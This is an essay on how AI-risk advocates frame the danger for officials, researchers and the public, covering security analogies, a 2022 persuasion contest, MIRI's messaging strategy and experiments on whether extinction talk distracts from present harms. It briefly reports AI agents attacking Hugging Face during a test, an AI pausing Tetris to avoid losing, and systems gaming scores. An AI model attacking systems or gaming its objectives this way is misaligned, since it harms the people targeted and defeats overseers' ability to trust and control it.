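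These should not be read as reactions to how the executives had framed the danger. The American position in 2026 was much the same as in 2025, when Kratsios told the Council that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records. The Council had also heard comparisons before 2026. At the 2025 meeting, South Korea's president recalled the UN's early concern with nuclear weapons, according to the Stimson Center. At the first meeting on the subject, in 2023, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", as reported in ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

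President Trump, who had spoken at the UN the day before the executives, also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. He said that AI would be bigger and that he was "not going to stifle growth". Altman used the same period to warn of upheaval. Both were right about the period, which brought enormous growth and misery, so the comparison could not settle what to do about AI.

Altman and Amodei also had a problem that better wording couldn't solve. Both told the Council they would slow down if they had to, but ABC News pointed out that each man's company had released new models in the week after he first called for a slower pace. An official who noticed had reason to doubt the warning, or to conclude that companies can't be relied on to restrain themselves.

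### Do officials prefer security comparisons and real incidents?

People who advise campaigners often say officials respond best to familiar security comparisons and to past events. The episodes in Britain, Washington and New York give some support to the advice about past events. Lieu referred to the attack on Hugging Face, and García Martínez says concrete examples of worrying behaviour help when talking to people whose own experience of AI has been disappointing.

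But officials and executives drew different conclusions from the same attack. Hinton thought it was a reason to slow down, and Lieu connected it with the need for a kill switch. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had defended itself with AI, and that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever". His argument calls for caution because, as Maas notes, publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, who can fix it, but people can't patch a society's weaknesses in the same way. So open models may well help a company repair its servers but be a poor defence against a biological weapon.

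Governments sometimes act before an incident. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, which armies had not yet used on any scale. Campaigners could describe the injury clearly enough without a long list of victims. Losing control of an advanced AI is harder to describe, because nobody can say exactly what the harm would be.

The evidence for the first part of the advice is weaker. British politicians signed a statement that began with extinction but also mentioned security. Amodei spoke of security to a body responsible for security, and the country most opposed to global rules did not change its position. In none of these episodes can we compare officials who heard a security argument with similar officials who heard another kind. The episodes also involve elected politicians, ministers and diplomats. Defence planners and intelligence analysts have different duties and may have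 access to secret evidence, so what persuades an MP is a poor guide to what would persuade them.

### What a security framing can hide

Security agencies have some advantages. They can handle secret information, know about weapons that a public body couldn't safely discuss, and can often act faster than a new regulator. Their help is probably essential in dealing with the danger that a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen.

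The drawback is that "security" usually brings to mind an enemy. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a campaign for the recognition in its title, led by Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, through ControlAI. Calling AI a "security threat" can mean at least two things. One is that a hostile country will build a superintelligence, which gives Britain a reason to help its allies build one first. Another is that any superintelligence is a threat, including an ally's, in which case helping them would be a disaster. ControlAI means the second, but a minister who heard only the phrase could easily act on the first.

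A minister might, for example, ask an intelligence agency to assess the threat from AI. The agency would probably count a rival's chips, estimate when its companies will catch up, and classify the report. The report could be accurate but not cover whether a company at home can control the system it is training. Because outside researchers couldn't read the report, the omission would be harder to notice. Secrecy would also make it harder for other countries to learn from an accident.

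The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so the attack doesn't fit the picture of a foreign enemy. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face used a Chinese model in its defence because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. An agency watching only for Chinese attacks would have missed the attacker and distrusted the model that helped Hugging Face defend itself.

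Treating AI as a consumer product would bring in a safety regulator instead of the military, but would leave a similar gap. Maas warns that product law may not cover risks that arise during development, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

Some speakers have described a security threat without naming an enemy. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that it faced a threat "that none of its members would choose" and that none could contain alone, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he said "is not a law of nature", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Bengio was still asking security officials to act, but his wording directs their attention to laboratories in their own country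 as well as abroad.

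## Should different audiences hear different accounts of the danger?

People who warn about AI can give everyone the same account, or they can talk to ministers about security, to researchers about flawed scores and to parents about chatbots. Audiences differ in what they know and can do, so changing the account seems considerate. But a speaker who does this may make claims to one audience that they wouldn't want another to hear.

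### A contest for arguments

In spring 2022 the Center for AI Safety offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. The announcement, *AI Safety Arguments Competition*, asked for paragraphs and for one-liners of at most 25 words, aimed at three audiences. The organisers thought policymakers might not know about recent advances and would care mostly about the effects on society and which policies would help. They expected technology executives to know the latest products but not how they worked inside, and to want to know which projects to fund and whom to hire. They expected machine-learning researchers to understand the technology and to ask what existential risk meant for their research, since they might have heard about it without acting on it.

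Many entries used familiar comparisons. One said that expecting advanced AI to preserve humanity is like an ant colony expecting property developers to spare its nest. Another argued that people have had nuclear weapons for 75 years and still don't know what to do about them, so it can't be too early to prepare for AGI. An entry for policymakers described an AI system that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

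The best example of tailoring was for cryptocurrency executives, who might ask why nobody could just switch off a dangerous AI. The suggested reply was to ask them why nobody can switch off bitcoin, which has no single off switch and which many people would fight to keep running. An executive who understands bitcoin would get the point at once, though the analogy fits a model with published weights much better than one that runs only on its developer's computers.

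The organisers promised to test the arguments on each audience afterwards. They received more than 800 entries, and 29 volunteers helped choose roughly the best tenth, which staff then checked for accuracy. The Center for AI Safety released this list in August 2022 without reporting any audience tests. It described the entries as points for others to build on, and asked anyone who planned to use them on the public to get in touch first.

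One forum user tried the list on somebody and thought it didn't work very well by itself. The user suspected that such lines look good mainly to people who already know the ideas. A trial on one person is hardly evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A newcomer who reads a sentence about gorillas can't fill in the rest of the argument the way somebody who has read Russell can.

### Persuasive or true?

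One reader of the announcement complained that the contest paid for convincing arguments rather than true ones, rewarded only one side and asked for one-liners. The reader thought the contest might still be worth running, but wanted people to feel slightly bad about it. The moderators of LessWrong took the announcement off the forum's front page, which they reserve for posts that explain rather than persuade. The organisers answered that they would reject misleading arguments and wanted sound ones that were also effective.

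That rule helps, but a speaker can still mislead an audience by choosing which true statements to make. According to one entry, *The New York Times* suggested in 1903 that powered flight might be a million years away, about ten weeks before it happened. A sceptic could answer with the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both forecasts were badly wrong, in opposite directions, and neither shows when anyone will build a superintelligence.

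Another participant asked GPT-3, an early language model, for one-liners, and it wrote lines such as "Machines that are smarter than us could easily become our masters," though it could have written reassurances just as easily if asked.

A company that opposed regulation could run the same contest with more money. By 2026, a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million, over 6,000 times the prize money. If both sides choose messages only for their effect, the richer side has the advantage. So campaigners with good arguments but little money have a practical reason to care whether audiences can tell a good argument from a bad one.

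One participant suggested giving half the prizes to arguments against worrying about AI. Another objected that paying for the other side's rhetoric would cancel out the benefit. A third pointed out that this objection assumes true conclusions have no advantage. A cheaper suggestion was to pay people to refute the entries, which would have removed weak arguments without producing new slogans.

The most useful proposal was to change what the contest measured. In an intellectual Turing test, a person who may not hold a view tries to explain it well enough to pass as one of its supporters. A participant suggested a multiple-choice version, in which people would hear an argument and then predict how somebody worried about AI would answer new questions.

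For example, after hearing the gorilla comparison, listeners could be asked whether the argument still works if the AI has no hostile feelings towards people. It does, because the comparison is about power. Someone who was only frightened might get this wrong, while someone who understood the argument but rejected it could get it right. The test has two weaknesses. People may lose interest before they understand anything, as the participant who proposed it admitted. People can also learn to reason well with a false theory, such as astrology, so a test of whether a message taught an idea still leaves someone to check whether the idea is true.

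### Saying the same thing to everyone

MIRI decided not to adapt its conclusion to the audience. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) explains that it wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It gives policymakers, their advisers and the public the same reason, which is that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

MIRI thinks plenty of other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and says that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. It also thinks audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Its most important reason is that it is asking for a lot. Politicians normally trade small concessions, and MIRI expects them to bargain any law on superintelligence down to something useless unless they understand what is at stake.

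MIRI gives every audience the same conclusion but adapts some of what it says. It writes basic material for most people and has more technical discussions with experts, partly because it wants them to hold its claims to a high standard. It asks governments that aren't ready for a shutdown to at least prepare the controls that would let them order one later.

Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives four reasons for talking about extinction directly rather than leading with jobs or terrorism. Leading with those would be dishonest, and people would notice, because arguments a speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly off. It would lead to the wrong laws, because a good rule about deepfakes would not stop a superintelligence. There may not be time to start with familiar problems and work up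 to extinction. And it is unnecessary, he says, because officials respond better to the direct version. He describes dinners at which other guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about a self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years.

Officials who have dinner with people worried about AI are not typical, and García Martínez had little success when she opened with extinction herself. But Soares also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who praised the book and called for precautions even though he doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction. So the blunt version can be useful even when it doesn't convince the listener.

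An honest account can also be inaccurate. MIRI is far more certain of catastrophe than most AI researchers, and a listener who heard only from MIRI wouldn't know that. How people receive a warning depends partly on who gives it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing.

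Campaigners can also have someone else deliver the same message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube science show *SciShow*, which drew 1.8 million views. This seems fair as long as viewers know who paid for it.

### Starting with jobs, children or data centres

The main argument for starting with a danger other than extinction is that extinction came last in the message tests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, also cites a British trial by the research group Social Change Lab, which measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The founder also notes that PauseAI, a campaign group, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, while a petition against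 a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march, so these numbers exaggerate the difference.

Messages about jobs came first in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, which included none about the environment. A campaigner who chose messages by test results alone would have switched from talking about jobs to talking about water and electricity within a few months, without learning anything new about how dangerous AI is.

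The founder argues that a rule people demand for one reason can later serve another. A coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of the British teenager Molly Russell. Her case helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which the government later extended to AI chatbots. California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session as one that makes leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Chatbot harms and catastrophic risks both require testing, incident reports and independent oversight, so public anger about chatbots might keep those rules in place for more advanced systems too.

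The founder calls this link unproven, and the examples give it little support. A year before California's law on catastrophic risks, the legislature had passed a stronger bill on AI safety testing, which the governor vetoed, so the later law probably didn't depend on the one about chatbots. The British law expanded only from one product that can harm its users to another. Neither example shows that worry about a product leads to control over what a company trains in its own laboratory.

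There is still a good argument for the coalition. A commenter on the post thinks extinction risk is massively overblown and won't join a movement that is only about extinction, but would join one about the harm AI is already doing. On another forum, someone compared such alliances to UFO enthusiasts and astronomers, who can both want better telescopes without agreeing about aliens.

### Is this a bait-and-switch?

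In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng accuses some organisations of something like a bait-and-switch. A shop does this when it advertises a cheap television it never meant to sell and then steers customers to an expensive one. Ng objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong.

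Whether the accusation is fair depends on what the campaigner believes. Suppose Anna expects AI to put many people out of work and also thinks it could end humanity. If she tells a trade union about both, but spends most of the meeting on jobs and asks for better redundancy pay, she hasn't tricked anyone. Now suppose Ben thinks data centres use very little water, but joins a town's campaign to protect its wells because a delay would slow down AI. He is doing what the shop did, because if the company found another source of water and the residents dropped their campaign, he would look for a new objection.

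Defenders of the indirect approach reply that the harms they talk about are real, and that safer products for children would be worth having even if they led to nothing else. This fully answers the objection in Anna's case but not in Ben's. Soares's charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to Anna, because she doesn't regard jobs as a pretext.

Some cases fall in between. The founder hopes that a parent who starts with companion chatbots will come to understand the wider danger, and says allies can be useful without sharing one's beliefs. If a campaign tells parents this when they join, they can decide for themselves. A mother who discovers a year later that the campaign chose chatbots as its topic because mothers respond to it might feel used, even if everything it told her was true.

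Ng goes too far when he treats message testing itself as a sign of bad faith, since a charity can in good faith test which true fact about malaria raises the most money. His comparison of the campaigners to oil companies that stirred up fear of nuclear power applies only to those who use a danger as cover for some other interest.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have made the opposite complaint for years, that talk of extinction is the distraction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* discusses it as an example of critics who want to push existential risk aside. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers responded to evidence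 of harm by calling for more research, and he says AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly American but including 1,500 British participants. Each person in the main groups saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups differed in subject rather than tone. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

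Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points.

The second experiment came closest to showing distraction. The headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

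This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop worrying about bias. But the critics also worry about limited resources, such as front pages, research grants and parliamentary time. A reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with ten days of hearings has to divide them between the two. MIRI and Soares have the opposite worry, that jobs and deepfakes will take up the hearings. The paper doesn't report whether headlines about present harms reduced concern about extinction.

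### When the audiences compare notes

Suppose a campaigner gives four talks in a week:

| Audience | What she says | What they are likely to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Defence committee | AI is like a nuclear weapon, and a rival may build it first | Secrecy and a faster national programme |
| Trade union | AI will take your members' jobs | Retraining, and limits on AI at work |
| Research conference | AI systems game their scores | Better tests, and access for outside researchers |
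| Public lecture | AI could leave us where we left the gorillas | A ban on superintelligence |

Each talk might be reasonable by itself. But she has encouraged the defence committee to back a faster programme, and in the public lecture she calls for a ban on it. Secrecy would also keep out the researchers she wants to let in, and limits on AI at work wouldn't stop a company from training a stronger system. If somebody puts the four recordings online, a journalist can fairly ask her which policy she supports.

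She might answer that she wants a treaty, because a superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it. That would be consistent, but then she should have said so to the defence committee, which may already have voted for the faster programme.

Campaigners have met smaller versions of this problem. A commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* reports that many people who fear for their jobs also think AI is a scam companies use to excuse layoffs, so telling them that AI is improving fast makes a campaigner sound like "their delusional boss". Someone on another forum argued that halting AI completely would now cause a recession, which would split people worried about jobs from people worried about extinction just as the second group got the halt it wanted.

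One contributor to the 2022 contest wrote a single argument in two versions. In the first, corporations are already superhuman intelligences. People tell them to do what shareholders want, the wish goes wrong as in "The Monkey's Paw", and everyone has to live with the result. The second version replaces corporations and shareholders with governments and voters. Together they make a fair point about any powerful organisation with a crude goal. If a speaker told the corporate version to the left and the government version to the right, both audiences would probably agree, but half the country would end up wanting the state to control AI and the other half would want to keep the state away from it.

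### What an honest speaker can change

A surgeon describing an operation uses plainer words with a patient than with a colleague, leaves out the names of the instruments and spends longer on the recovery. But she tells nervous and calm patients the same risk of death, and she makes sure the consent form each one signs is for the operation she will perform.

A speaker on AI can likewise change the vocabulary, the examples, the order and the amount of detail. They can talk to a union about jobs and to engineers about the boat that went in circles. Their estimate of the danger, their doubts about it and the policy they want should stay the same. If they have another reason for wanting that policy, they should say so before asking for support.

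Omissions are harder to judge, because every short talk leaves out nearly everything. An omission matters if the missing part would change what the listener agrees to. A parent can sign a petition for age checks on chatbots without hearing about instrumental convergence, but a lawmaker who agrees that AI should be "as safe as a bridge" needs to be told that this standard would, for now, amount to a ban on superintelligence.
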